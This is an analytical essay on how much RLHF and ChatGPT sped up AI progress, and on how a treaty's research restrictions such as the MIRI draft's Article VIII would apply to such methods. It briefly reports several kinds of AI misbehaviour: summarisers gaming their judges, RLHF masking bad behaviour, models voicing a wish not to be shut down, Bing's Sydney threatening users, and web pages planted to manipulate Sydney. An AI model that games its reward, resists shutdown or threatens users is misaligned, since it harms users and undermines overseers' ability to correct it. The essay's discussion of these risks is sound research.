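Habryka guessed that ChatGPT was equivalent to about $10 billion of added investment in AI capabilities, because it started an arms race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's valuation. Christiano at first thought this unreasonable. He listed other things that had also shaped AI investment, such as OpenAI's existence, the effectiveness of transformers and Google's leadership, and objected that if each received this much credit, their combined effects would far exceed the total variation to be explained.

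Habryka answered with a rough calculation. He put total AI investment in 2023 at $200-500 billion, with about $100 billion going to startups and other new organisations and the rest spent inside companies such as Google and Microsoft. He guessed that this total could easily be 50% higher or lower from year to year, and that products and the excitement around them accounted for about half of that variation, or $50-125 billion. ChatGPT's $10 billion would then be 8-20% of the variation due to products, which didn't seem too large a share for the most successful AI product to date.

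Christiano himself pointed out a mistake in the arithmetic, in defence of Habryka's estimate. When many independent causes add up, the variance of the total is the sum of their variances (the squares of their typical sizes), but its typical size is not the sum of their typical sizes. In his example, a total typically varies by $100 billion, and a hundred independent causes could each be responsible for a swing of $10 billion, because 100 × 10² = 100². Many $10 billion effects can therefore coexist without double counting, which makes Christiano's first objection much weaker.

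Once Christiano saw how broadly Habryka was defining AI investment, he said he was probably happy to agree. An extra $10 billion is a 2-5% increase on a total of $200-500 billion. A third commenter thought that total was inflated. If four large companies each invested $50 billion, at a cost of $900,000 per employee, including equipment, each would have about 55,000 people working on AI out of a staff of 100,000 to 200,000. This commenter guessed $50 billion for the major companies together. Adding Habryka's $100 billion for startups gives a total of $150 billion, and $10 billion would be nearly 7% of it. The smaller total makes the $10 billion more important, but it also makes it a little harder to believe that one product was responsible for so much.

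The remaining disagreement was about time. On the crude assumption that progress is proportional to spending, an extra 2-5% of spending for one year produces an extra 2-5% of a year's progress, or between one and two and a half weeks. Christiano estimated the effect at less than a week for a one-year boost and one to two weeks for a lasting one. He thought ChatGPT had accelerated AI in other ways too, and overall he estimated that without its release, artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do most of the intellectual work people do, would arrive one to four weeks later.

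Habryka's estimate was 8-16 weeks. He thought the money ChatGPT attracted would go toward AGI much more directly than most AI spending, so he multiplied its effect by three to five. Applying this multiplier to the crude calculation above gives about 3 to 13 weeks. The rest of his estimate came from a small chance that ChatGPT had greatly changed the race between companies. He admitted that the multiplier was based on little more than an earlier guess that a dollar spent on AI applications speeds up AGI about a tenth as much as a dollar spent on AGI research.

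These figures are for ChatGPT as a whole, and RLHF accounts for only part of its effect. Habryka attributed at least half to RLHF, which implies that it sped up AI by at least four to eight weeks. Christiano didn't name a share, but he thought supervised training on good dialogues would have had a very similar effect, so the share he would give RLHF must be low. The table uses 10% for him as an illustration.

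| Estimated effect of releasing ChatGPT | If RLHF gets 10% of the credit | If RLHF gets 50% of the credit |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano: 1-4 weeks | About 1-3 days | 3.5-14 days |
| Habryka: 8-16 weeks | About 6-11 days | 4-8 weeks |

The estimates range from about a day to about two months. Christiano's figure of a few days is for his personal responsibility, which is a different quantity because he was one of several people who developed RLHF and because the figure includes his other work on language models. Comparing "a few days" directly with "eight weeks" therefore makes the gap between the two men's estimates look wider than it was.

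These numbers are estimates rather than measurements. Habryka raised his estimate of ChatGPT's impact by 50% because analysts estimated in February 2023 that it had reached 100 million monthly users within two months. That increase would make the $10 billion about $15 billion.

He also worried that ChatGPT had drawn more companies into the race, an effect that a count of weeks doesn't measure. He regarded Microsoft and Google as much less careful than the existing AI labs, and he expected their commitment to make regulation much harder. Another commenter suggested it could make regulation easier, since large companies often welcome rules that burden smaller rivals and a sudden shock can frighten the public into supporting such rules. Both effects seem to have occurred to some degree. Spending on AI rose steeply, but governments also held their first international summit on AI safety less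 than a year after ChatGPT came out, and it is hard to imagine the summit happening so soon without ChatGPT.

### Whether supervised fine-tuning would have done as well

How much credit RLHF deserves depends on what OpenAI could have done instead. The most obvious substitute was supervised fine-tuning on good conversations. Christiano thought ChatGPT's success came mostly from a free and convenient chat interface, which let the public discover how far language models had already come. Habryka thought supervised training was a worse product technology because good examples would be harder to produce and developers would have less control over the details, including whether the system said anything scandalous. He considered scandalous output the biggest problem with earlier chatbots. Christiano replied that their biggest problem was that the underlying models were far weaker.

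The cleanest comparison comes from the InstructGPT experiments, where people preferred the RLHF model to the supervised one about 73% of the time. Both started from GPT-3, but the RLHF model had also learned from the contractors' rankings on about 33,000 further prompts, so some of its advantage may have come from extra human work rather than from reinforcement learning. *InstructGPT, and the arrival of RLHF*, a blog post written soon after the paper, proposed an experiment to separate the effects of the algorithm from those of the preference data. The results would have been very useful a year later.

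A second comparison is between two of OpenAI's commercial models, text-davinci-002, which had supervised tuning on highly rated answers, and text-davinci-003, which had full RLHF. Users' reports differed. One commenter under Christiano's post, who had worked with OpenAI's models most days for a year, saw a large improvement from the original GPT-3 to 002 and a much less clear one from 002 to 003. Another had run several small Turing tests on 002 with unimpressive results, and found ChatGPT qualitatively better at dialogue on the day it came out. 002 also had a better base model, GPT-3.5, so supervised tuning can't account for all of its improvement over GPT-3.

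A few weeks into the dispute, Microsoft's new Bing chatbot, which called itself Sydney, insulted and threatened some of its early users. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, guessed from its behavior that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. Habryka took this as evidence for his side. He argued that if the guess was right, using OpenAI's RLHF instead of supervised training could make an unviable product viable.

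Sydney is weak evidence, even if the guess was right. One reply pointed out that Sydney repeated itself a lot, while text-davinci-002 and an early version of Google's LaMDA did not, even though both lacked RLHF. That suggests Microsoft had done its supervised training badly. Sydney could also search the web, and some users were deliberately planting pages for it to find, an attack that didn't exist for ChatGPT. Microsoft later confirmed that the new Bing ran on an early version of GPT-4, so its base model also differed from ChatGPT's.

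Still, the episode led one commenter to offer a more careful version of Habryka's claim, guessing that RLHF improves the good answers only modestly but does more to reduce how often the system produces terrible ones. Ordinary benchmarks measure average performance on tame questions, so they would miss most of this effect. A company deciding whether to release a chatbot under its own name cares a lot about the worst answers, especially once thousands of people are trying to provoke them. In 2016, Microsoft had withdrawn another chatbot, Tay, within a day of releasing it because users had taught it to post racist messages.

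There is some evidence for Christiano's side too. Character.AI's chatbots impressed people and seemed to rely on prompts and on fine-tuning with role-play dialogues, but the startup hadn't disclosed its methods and may have used RLHF as well. Researchers at Meta and several universities published a better test, called LIMA, in May 2023. They fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter base model on just 1,000 carefully chosen examples, with no reinforcement learning. Human judges usually found its answers at least as good as those of text-davinci-003, though the judges preferred GPT-4's answers to LIMA's more often than not.

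LIMA shows that a small team could make a good assistant without RLHF by the spring of 2023. It doesn't quite show that OpenAI could have done so in November 2022. LIMA's base model was newer than OpenAI's, and by then everyone had seen from ChatGPT what a good assistant's answers look like, which makes it easier to choose 1,000 examples of them. Judges also rated answers to fairly ordinary requests, so the experiment provides little evidence about hostile users. Leading developers kept using preference training afterwards, which suggests that they thought it was worth the expense, although even a small improvement can justify the expense in a close race.

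Supervised training and RLHF overlap in what they change. *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, a lecture for students, gives the example of a base model prompted with "The president of the United States in 2006 was". The model supplies George W. Bush and then continues with the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona, as if it were completing a list. A model with further training gives the name, adds his dates in office and stops. Supervised examples can teach a model to answer this way. The lecture attributes the next step, ChatGPT's more direct and conversational answers, to RLHF, but it also uses "RLHF-tuned" loosely for models with any such further training.

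Christiano seems closer to the truth about ordinary answers. A ChatGPT trained only with supervised learning would probably have been a bit worse, but it would still have astonished people who had never talked to a language model. Habryka's view is more plausible for the worst answers, but the main evidence for it is one badly behaved Microsoft product whose training method is unknown. A share of 50% looks too high on this evidence, but estimating how much too high would require properly comparing ChatGPT with a supervised version under attack.

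### Whether someone else would have developed RLHF

Christiano also argued that others would have developed RLHF without him, and said he had never thought otherwise. In his view, the reason to develop it early was to start on the next problem sooner and to steer developers towards a clean method with an adjustable reward before they settled on a collection of hacks.

Habryka recalled these conversations differently. He said that for about two years he had been warning that RLHF would remove an obstacle to selling AI products. The usual answer, as he remembered it, was that if RLHF were so valuable commercially, people who cared only about capabilities would already be working on it, and they weren't. He also remembered RLHF researchers telling him that their work probably wouldn't happen without them. That claim is somewhat at odds with the argument that the work's side effects don't matter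 because somebody else would have done it.

The record of who used RLHF before ChatGPT favours Habryka. He pointed out that no lab focused on capabilities had set up its own RLHF system between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, a gap he put at a year and a half. It was really about two and a half years, which strengthens his point. Anthropic had an RLHF system, but its founders came from OpenAI. DeepMind described an RLHF chatbot called Sparrow in September 2022, but one of Sparrow's senior developers, Irving, had started OpenAI's language team. Most of the known projects trace back to the same small group.

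Christiano's best counterexample was John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI. Christiano believed that Schulman's team had built ChatGPT, and Schulman led its creation according to the description of a later podcast interview, *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)*. Schulman was an expert in reinforcement learning who had turned to language models after seeing GPT-3. Christiano thought that Schulman would obviously have done RLHF or something equally good. Habryka replied that Schulman also cared about safety and might have stayed away from RLHF if someone had argued forcefully that it would speed up commercialisation. Christiano doubted this because Schulman wanted to make useful things.

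The question hardly matters after March 2022, when the InstructGPT results came out. *InstructGPT, and the arrival of RLHF* notes that InstructGPT's advantage over the much larger GPT-3 should interest even people who cared only about capabilities. Once that result was published, somebody would have copied the method. It is much less certain how long such a result would have taken without OpenAI's safety team. It seems possible that it would have come a year or two later, or that developers would have got by with supervised training and not bothered with RLHF.

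One critic thought the argument was self-defeating. If others would have done RLHF anyway, the critic reasoned, then Christiano's work had no effect, and if they wouldn't have, it was harmful because it advanced capabilities. Christiano replied that the main effect anything has in science and engineering is to make something happen sooner or in a different way. Any harm from advancing capabilities also has to be weighed against the work's benefits to judge whether the work was harmful overall.

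Christiano's logic is right, but the critic noticed that it shrinks the benefits of his work as well as the harms. If RLHF would have arrived two years later anyway, his work gave both safety researchers and companies two extra years with a useful tool, so he can't discount the harm and still count the benefit in full. He answered that speeding up AI did little harm in the early years. So few people were working to reduce AI risks in 2018 that losing a week of their time later on mattered little, and it was plausibly good for the public to wake up to AI a week earlier.

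The argument so far concerns one researcher's choice. A treaty would also bind the people who would otherwise have done the work. If a rule in 2017 had forbidden RLHF everywhere, neither Schulman's team nor DeepMind could have developed it. "Someone else would have done it" is therefore a decent defence of Christiano, but it is hardly an argument against a general restriction. The effect of a restriction depends on whether the methods that remain legal can do the same job. If supervised fine-tuning could, a ban on RLHF would have delayed AI by very little. If it couldn't, the ban might have held back commercial chatbots until someone found another way to make them presentable, which could have taken far longer than the eight weeks in the table.

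### Effects that the estimates left out

The 2023 estimates were mostly based on one path, in which RLHF led to ChatGPT and ChatGPT led to investment. RLHF may also have affected AI progress earlier, by giving people a reason to build larger language models. In a recorded conversation among the founders of Anthropic, Dario Amodei, who managed Christiano at OpenAI in 2017, says that RLHF was "the whole reason for scaling these models up", because the existing models weren't smart enough to train that way. Another founder says that the scaling work, which took place within OpenAI's safety team, was also motivated by the team's belief that forecasting AI trends would help get its concerns taken seriously.

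That recollection, from one of the people responsible, came years later and is probably too neat, though Amodei had told a journalist something similar in 2019. He said he wanted a language model strong enough to have a meaningful conversation about human values. Other people wanted bigger models too. Alec Radford, who developed the first GPT model, was collecting larger datasets for his own reasons while Amodei's colleagues trained larger networks. When a commenter claimed that GPT had begun as an alignment strategy, Christiano called this false. Google researchers with no such aim had introduced transformers, and Radford's method was a natural way to use them. Both accounts can be true, since safety researchers could have sped up the growth of models they had not invented.

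If Amodei is even partly right, this path could matter more than ChatGPT. Habryka guessed that the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 increased AI investment more than the step from GPT-3.5 to ChatGPT. If so, a modest contribution to GPT-3 could have increased investment as much as a large contribution to ChatGPT. Christiano came close to conceding the point. Of the arguments for a negative impact, he took most seriously the one about safety-minded people helping to train language models, and he considered RLHF a lesser issue. But the two are hard to separate if some of those people were training large models in order to use RLHF on them.

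The other omission became visible only later. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer, and developers train them with reinforcement learning. OpenAI announced the first well-known one, o1, in September 2024 but disclosed little about its training. The Chinese company DeepSeek published more about its model, R1, in January 2025. DeepSeek trained an experimental version, R1-Zero, without human preferences or supervised examples. It rewarded the model mainly for correct answers to problems in subjects such as mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers.

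DeepSeek's training method closely resembles RLHF. It used a simplified relative of PPO and kept a penalty, like the one in OpenAI's early RLHF papers, for drifting from a reference model. RLHF had also given OpenAI years of practice at running reinforcement learning on large language models, along with the software and staff this requires. Some of that very likely helped with o1.

Training a model on mathematics problems with known answers owes little to RLHF. It goes back to the older and simpler setting of simulated robots and games, where the computer supplies the score and for which OpenAI's researchers developed PPO in 2017. Because a correct answer is harder to fake than a pleasing one, this method avoids much of the trouble with training too hard against a reward model, and developers can keep training for much longer. A lab with PPO and a good base model had most of what it needed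 for this kind of training, and the base model was probably the scarcer of the two.

RLHF probably made reasoning models arrive somewhat earlier, more through accumulated engineering than through any discovery, but whether by weeks or a year is very hard to say. Even a few months could outweigh everything in the table, because these models made AI systems better at mathematics and programming, which bears more directly on AGI than a popular chatbot does. An estimate of RLHF's total effect should therefore have a long upper tail, and the figures from 2023 are better read as estimates of its commercial effect alone.

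### What safety research got in return

Christiano's case for the benefits of RLHF depends heavily on its being a first step, and he acknowledged that the next steps took longer than he had planned. The argument he found most compelling against his work having had much impact was that most of the follow-up research did not work well with GPT-3 and seemed to start working only with later models. He had expected debate and similar schemes to become interesting with models the size of Curie, a smaller version of GPT-3, but was off by a factor of about 100. Safety researchers could have waited for companies to develop RLHF for their own reasons and spent the time on something that worked at a smaller scale. The delay is a serious problem for his case because the main reason for doing RLHF early was to reach the harder problems early.

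Critics also worried that RLHF hides problems. It trains a model to stop doing things that look bad, but bad behavior that looks fine remains, so developers may feel safe and neglect deeper solutions. Christiano answered that researchers can still study models that haven't been trained with RLHF. He added that they can also train a model under a weak judge and check the results with a stronger one, which produces realistic examples of the failures people worry about. He thought that without RLHF, developers would cover up the same problems with cruder fixes.

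OpenAI's history gives him some support. The 2019 summarisers that copied whole sentences were a small, harmless example of systems learning to satisfy their judges instead of doing the task, and the researchers largely fixed the problem within a year. But they could fix it because they could read the posts and see what had gone wrong. The critics worry about work that nobody can check in this way, and success with Reddit summaries gives little reassurance about that.

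A related objection is that RLHF is less safe than the alternatives. Christiano granted that there is a simple reason to prefer imitation, since a model that copies people won't deliberately do things they wouldn't, while a model that seeks reward may find creative and harmful ways to get it. Some commenters went further and argued that a pure text predictor has no goals of its own, and that RLHF removes this useful property. They pointed to an Anthropic paper, *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), in which RLHF models expressed a desire not to be shut down. Another commenter noted that large models without RLHF behaved much the same way in that paper. Christiano added that nearly all the supposed differences between text predictors and RLHF models already appear with supervised fine-tuning. If he was right, a ban on RLHF that pushed developers towards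 supervised training would have preserved very little of the property these critics valued.

The physicist and writer Michael Nielsen made a broader criticism in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (2023). He compared practical alignment work to the systems that control when a nuclear bomb goes off. Reliable controls help make a nuclear arsenal possible, because nobody would build bombs that exploded at random. If ChatGPT had behaved like Tay, he wrote, AI would still be getting minor mentions on the inside pages of newspapers. Nielsen admired Christiano's candour but thought Christiano was only partially facing up to how much his work would hasten dangerous systems.

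The comparison explains well why safety work can be commercially valuable. It is less informative about RLHF in particular, because supervised training and filters also make a chatbot behave, and Nielsen didn't try to estimate how much worse ChatGPT would have been with those alone. He made a sharper point in *ASI existential risk* (2025), where he argued that the fundamental problem is the raw power that superintelligence would confer, whether or not the system ever escapes human control. On that view, an obedient system is still dangerous, since it will obey people who want to do terrible things. InstructGPT is a mild early example, because it became more toxic than GPT-3 when told to be toxic. Better obedience therefore counts as progress for someone who mainly fears that AI will escape control, but is much less of a benefit to someone who mainly fears what people will do with it.

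Christiano's decision in 2017 to develop RLHF looks reasonable. The work was likely to speed up commercial AI only slightly, he had good grounds for thinking that human feedback would be central to later safety methods, and such methods do need something like it. The case is weaker than he made it sound, because the follow-up work was slow to pay off and the speed-up through larger models and reasoning models could be many times the few days he estimated. A worldwide ban would have been hard to justify on the evidence at the time, and it isn't clearly justified in hindsight either, since supervised fine-tuning would still have been available.

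Later work on RLHF is harder to justify. The first papers answered the open question of whether people could train AI systems with a practical amount of feedback. A later paper that makes the method more efficient helps companies about as much but doesn't answer such a basic question. Christiano himself rejected the idea that improving or studying RLHF automatically counts as alignment research. He wanted each project to include an argument that it would help fix an important failure, and suggested projects such as training systems to answer correctly when human judges can't easily check the result.

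## Definitions by effect on capabilities

People who want to halt AI progress are worried about what AI systems will be able to do, so the most direct rule restricts research according to its effect on capabilities. Such a rule covers a piece of research R if

Δ(R) > T,

where Δ(R) is the change that R makes to some measure of AI capability and T is a threshold. To make this usable, drafters have to choose between measured and expected effects, decide whether indirect effects count, pick a measure, and set the threshold. The verdict on RLHF depends on all four choices.

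A rule based on measured effects can't apply until somebody has run the experiments, and by then the method exists. A rule based on expected effects can apply earlier but depends on forecasts. Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, objects to sorting research by impact partly because impact is so hard to predict. Drafters would also have to decide how to count unlikely but large gains. Suppose an assessor at the end of 2020 gave RLHF a 20% chance of making a general assistant as good as an untuned model 100 times larger, and an 80% chance of making no difference. That forecast can be summarized by three different multipliers. The most likely one is 1, the ordinary average is 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 1 = 20.8, and the average on a logarithmic scale, the usual scale for comparing amounts of computation, is 100^0.2, or about 2.5. A rule with a tenfold threshold would cover RLHF only if it used the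 ordinary average.

A method's direct effect is the change in the systems that developers train with it. Indirect effects come through other people, for example when a popular product attracts investors who pay for larger models. Possible measures include test scores, people's ratings and the computation saved, and these can give different results for the same model. A threshold also needs a baseline, since a method that improves greatly on an untouched base model may improve little on the best inexpensive alternative.

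### Article VIII of the MIRI draft

Article VIII of Scher and colleagues' draft treaty is the most detailed rule of this kind. It restricts only research that "would materially advance toward ASI" or would undermine verification of the treaty. They define ASI, or artificial superintelligence, as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. New methods for training general-purpose systems are restricted if they would "significantly increase model capabilities toward superintelligent performance" or "dramatically reduce" the computation needed to develop such systems.

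The word "would" makes this a test of expected effects. The article doesn't name a measure, and it uses adverbs instead of a numerical threshold. Two honest assessors could easily disagree about whether halving the computation is dramatic. If algorithms improve about threefold a year, as the draft assumes, a twofold saving equals seven to eight months of ordinary progress. The article is also unclear about indirect effects. "Materially advance toward ASI" is loose enough to include a product that draws in billions of dollars, but the clause on training methods mentions only capabilities and computation.

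The article is also partly a list. It names advances in making AI chips and the design of faster or more efficient ones, with no minimum effect for either. Distributed training methods qualify if they would allow ASI development outside monitored facilities, or if researchers have specifically optimised them to evade the treaty's limits on computation. The second condition depends partly on the researcher's purpose. Combining a list with definitions by effect makes some sense. A more efficient chip helps with almost any AI work, so naming the field is a reasonable shortcut, whereas the effect of a training method depends on the model and the task.

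The explanatory notes to Article VIII describe a much broader ban than the article itself. According to the notes, the ban would need to cover all research that might make AI systems more capable or more efficient to train, including advances in post-training, the stage that includes RLHF. An official who followed the notes would almost certainly have restricted RLHF by 2022, while one who followed the article would first have had to decide whether RLHF's effect was significant. The treaty's technical body could revise the categories later, but it would need an initial interpretation to work from.

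The version of *Article VIII* on the companion website to MIRI's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* covers any improvement to the methods used to create frontier models that would increase their capabilities or "the efficiency of AI development, deployment, or use". It has no qualifying adverbs and no exemption for applications. If GPT-3 counted as a frontier model in 2022, this version would very likely have covered InstructGPT, because customers no longer had to write long prompts full of examples to get a useful answer.

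The version by Scher and colleagues exempts research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis or industrial automation, but only if the research "does not advance general cognitive capabilities". The exemption doesn't specify whether an assessor should look at the trained system or the training method, which were very different in the case of RLHF.

### Applying the rule from 2017 to 2022

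At the end of 2017, RLHF had no measurable effect on language models. On simulated robots, it had performed almost as well as training on the true reward, which is a slight loss by any benchmark. Benchmarks were bad at showing its real advantage because they need a way to score performance, and RLHF was meant for tasks without one. RLHF would have passed a test of measured effects. It would probably have been allowed under Article VIII too, since "robotics for specific tasks" is on the article's list of research to encourage. To restrict RLHF, an assessor would have had to rely on Christiano and colleagues' claims about how much the method might expand what reinforcement learning could do.

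By the end of 2020, RLHF's measured effect was large but narrow. People preferred the summaries of an RLHF model to those of a supervised model ten times its size, and a tenfold reduction in size is dramatic by most standards. But the task was summarising Reddit posts, which looks very much like a specific application. An assessor who examined the trained model would have found that it could do little besides summarise, and would have granted the exemption. Stiennon and colleagues expected the method to work wherever people can compare outputs, however, so an assessor who considered the method instead might well have refused.

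The second assessor would have been right about what came next, but it is hard to base a rule on such predictions. Methods developed for one application could very often work for others too. If potential generality were enough to lose the exemption, a better technique for reading medical scans could lose it, since techniques for recognising images usually transfer. Officials would need some evidence of transfer. The evidence they had in 2020 was that a model trained on Reddit posts could also summarise news, which is transfer between subjects but not between tasks.

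In March 2022 Ouyang and colleagues supplied the missing evidence with InstructGPT, a general assistant, so the exemption no longer applied. Whether the definition restricted the research then depended on how capabilities were measured, because people's ratings showed a large gain while several academic benchmarks showed a small loss. In April Bai and colleagues reported better benchmark results, which strengthened the case for restriction but did not settle how large an effect should count. The release of text-davinci-003 in late November did not add a new kind of measurement.

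### Converting gains into computation

One way to compare such different results is to express them all in terms of training computation. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) defines the compute-equivalent gain of a technique as the factor by which training computation would have to increase to get the same improvement without the technique. For example, the gain is 5 if an ordinary model would need an estimated five times the training computation to match a model that uses the technique.

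This measure suits a treaty that limits computation, because it shows how far a technique undermines the limit. Davidson and colleagues published it a year after ChatGPT's release, but their figures for InstructGPT come from OpenAI's results, so an assessor in March 2022 could have made the same calculation.

OpenAI had trained every size of GPT-3 on the same amount of text, about 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), so computation was roughly proportional to the number of parameters. Judging by people's ratings, supervised fine-tuning improved a well-prompted GPT-3 more than making it 30 times larger would have, and RLHF improved the fine-tuned model more than making that model 130 times larger would have. Davidson and colleagues multiplied the two figures and got a gain of more than 3,900 for the whole procedure. Taken literally, this means that a prompted GPT-3 would have needed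 over five trillion parameters to match the smallest InstructGPT, but nobody had built or tested a GPT-3 that large.

They call this figure "overly optimistic" because it rests on people's ratings, which the training was designed to raise. On many academic benchmarks they found little or no gain. The exceptions were two collections of summaries and TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, where the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, for a gain of more than 130.

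| Measure | Compute-equivalent gain of InstructGPT's training | Covered by a tenfold threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| People's ratings of answers to customers' requests | More than 3,900 | Yes |
| TruthfulQA and two summarising datasets | More than 130 | Yes |
| Many other academic benchmarks | About 1 (no gain) | No |
| Two reading tests and French-to-English translation | Below 1 (a loss) | No |

It is tempting to conclude from the small model's victory that RLHF saved a factor of 135 in computation, the ratio of the two models' sizes. One problem is that a ratio like this depends as much on how badly the ordinary method works as on how well the new one does. Suppose that ratings rise by b points each time computation increases tenfold, and that a technique adds g points. The compute-equivalent gain is then

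C′/C = 10^(g/b).

If a technique adds 10 points and a tenfold increase in computation also adds 10, the technique's compute-equivalent gain is 10. If the tenfold increase adds only 5, the gain is 100, and if it adds 1, the gain is ten billion, though the technique is equally good in all three cases. In OpenAI's tests, making GPT-3 130 times larger raised its ratings by less than a good prompt did, so almost any technique that addressed the real problem would have had an enormous compute-equivalent gain.

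On TruthfulQA, a more extreme case, the smallest InstructGPT did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of the same size. If it beat the largest GPT-3 on the same score, GPT-3 must have become less truthful as it grew. In that case, no amount of extra computation would have closed the gap, so the ratio is meaningless.

The saving also depends on whether a developer needs what the measure records. A developer who needed polite and relevant answers to everyday requests could have saved a great deal by using the small model, but it could not have replaced the larger model for one who needed broad knowledge or skill at reading difficult passages. GPT-3 was also easier to beat than a better-trained model of its size would have been. OpenAI had trained the largest version on no more text than the smallest, and later research showed that a model of that size should have had far more.

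Even a heavily discounted gain would probably pass a tenfold threshold on the tasks that customers cared about, and the training took little compute. Davidson and colleagues estimated that it used about 0.3% as much as GPT-3's original training. That looks too low, because they counted only the text processed, and reinforcement learning uses more compute per word than ordinary training. OpenAI's own figures come to about 1.8%, which is still very little.

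A threshold that applied to all techniques and was low enough to cover RLHF on a broad set of measures would also cover ordinary advice about how to write a prompt. Davidson and colleagues looked at more than a dozen techniques and found that most had a gain above 5, and many above 20. Including a few solved examples in the prompt had a gain of more than 26 on one set of language tests, and asking a model to reason step by step had a gain of about 9 on some tests. Neither requires training the model, and any user can do both.

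### New abilities or hidden ones

Effect-based rules also have trouble with elicitation, which means getting a model to show abilities it already has. If RLHF only does this, then in one sense it doesn't increase capabilities, and a developer could argue that Article VIII never applied.

InstructGPT offers some support for this argument. It could answer questions about computer code, but Ouyang and colleagues noted that GPT-3 could do the same with more careful prompting. InstructGPT was fine-tuned on a few tens of thousands of prompts, few of them about code. These probably taught it that a question about code calls for an answer, rather than teaching it to program.

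Since 2025 researchers have been arguing about the same issue in reasoning models, where it is easier to study because a computer can check the answers. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning on problems in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. They used a measure called pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts is correct. A model that succeeds with probability p on each attempt solves the problem within k attempts with probability

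1 − (1 − p)^k.

A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. If a base model has that 1% success rate on two problems, A and B, reinforcement learning might raise the rate to 80% on A and lower it to zero on B. The average success rate on a single attempt would then rise from 1% to 40%, but the average chance of at least one success in 256 attempts would fall from 92% to 50%.

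Yue and colleagues found roughly this pattern. The trained models did better with one attempt or a few, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. To rule out lucky guesses, the researchers read the solutions to each model's 25 hardest solved problems from a set of school-level questions. The base model had at least one sound chain of reasoning for 24 of its problems, and the trained model for 23. They concluded that current reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to find solutions it could already produce. Distillation, in which a model learns from the answers of a stronger one, did add new abilities.

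Other researchers soon disputed this. A team at Nvidia trained a small model for much longer and on a wider range of problems, and reported in May 2025 that it could solve some tasks on which its starting model failed in every attempt. The dispute continued in June 2026, when *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) appeared with a title that contradicts Yue and colleagues. (A curriculum is a planned order for the training problems, usually from easier to harder.) Yue and colleagues had tested publicly available models of up to 32 billion parameters, and themselves suggested that larger-scale training or repeated interaction with an environment might produce new abilities. Although their experiments are good evidence about the training runs they examined, they are rather weak evidence about what the largest companies can do with far more computation.

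Their experiments also didn't involve human preferences, so they can't show what RLHF does. RLHF has a similar structure, though. It raises the probability of answers that score well, and its penalty for drifting from the starting model discourages answers which that model would almost never give. It would be surprising if a short run of RLHF added more new ability than a long run of training on mathematics.

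A treaty shouldn't depend on the outcome of this dispute, because the distinction matters less for safety than it first appears. Hundreds of attempts are only useful to someone who can tell which one succeeded, which is possible for a program with good tests but not for business advice or a long plan. Small differences in reliability also compound over long tasks. A system that gets each step right 90% of the time has about a 0.003% chance of completing a hundred steps without a mistake, while one that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 37% chance. Training that improves reliability can therefore make a system capable of new work, even if it adds no new knowledge.

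A rule that covered only new abilities would also be oddly targeted. If Yue and colleagues are right, it would restrict distillation, which can't take a model much beyond its teacher, but not the reinforcement learning that made the best reasoning models so strong. Distillation is a separate concern for a treaty that caps computation, because it moves abilities into smaller, cheaper models. It seems better to count whatever people can get from a model with a practical amount of money and effort. By that standard, both RLHF and good prompts increased capabilities in 2022.

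### Effects through usefulness and investment

RLHF's critics mostly worried about its commercial effects rather than benchmark scores. Habryka's estimate that ChatGPT was equivalent to about $10 billion of added investment was about a product that people wanted to use and companies wanted to copy. A model can attract customers without becoming much more capable, so an assessor who correctly applied a capability test in 2022 could have cleared RLHF and missed the harm that its critics later stressed.

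There is a respectable argument for counting such indirect effects. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, point out that accidents in complex systems rarely have a single root cause. Safety culture, competitive pressure and the cost of safety features all contribute. They therefore think safety researchers should not have to show a direct link between their work and a particular failure. If indirect benefits count, indirect harms presumably should too. InstructGPT arguably produced some of each, since it made a form of alignment cheap enough for companies to adopt and also gave them a more competitive product.

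A rule that covered commercial appeal would have applied to RLHF by March 2022 at the latest. It would also have applied to the free chat interface, which Christiano thought had more to do with ChatGPT's success than RLHF did. Lower prices, faster answers, voice input and support for more languages also attract customers and investors. So does a filter that stops a chatbot from posting racist messages, the problem that led Microsoft to withdraw Tay. Such a rule would penalise safety work in proportion to its success, because companies sell more of a product that people can trust. It would also conflict with the part of Article VIII that encourages applications in medicine and science, some of which would presumably make a lot of money.

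Indirect effects would also work differently under a treaty. Between 2017 and 2022, companies could spend the money that a successful product attracted on larger training runs. A cap on computation would largely prevent this use of the money, which most worried Habryka, though the money might still pay for lobbying against the treaty or for research that the treaty hadn't restricted. This is a good reason not to ban research for its commercial appeal, even for someone who accepts his view of what RLHF did. Without a treaty, there is no such cap, so a safety researcher choosing a project should take indirect effects more seriously.

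### Capabilities externalities and "Safetywashing"

Before ChatGPT came out, some safety researchers were already trying to separate safety from capabilities, and had reached a view about training on preferences. Dan Hendrycks, who now directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation in San Francisco, uses the term "capabilities externalities" for the ways safety research makes AI more capable as a side effect. In a forum post from about the same time as the paper with Mazeika, Hendrycks and a co-author estimated how much general capabilities would improve as a result of progress in each of a series of research areas.

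Research on making AI systems averse to gaining power did well, because it would if anything make them less capable. So did research on honesty, as long as researchers defined it narrowly. Honesty requires only that a model's statements match its beliefs, whereas truthfulness also requires them to be correct, and making models correct more often is ordinary capabilities research. Learning people's preferences about tasks, such as which of two summaries they like more, did badly. The post says this has "obvious externalities: humans prefer smarter models". The authors instead recommended teaching models about more lasting values, such as wellbeing and impartiality.

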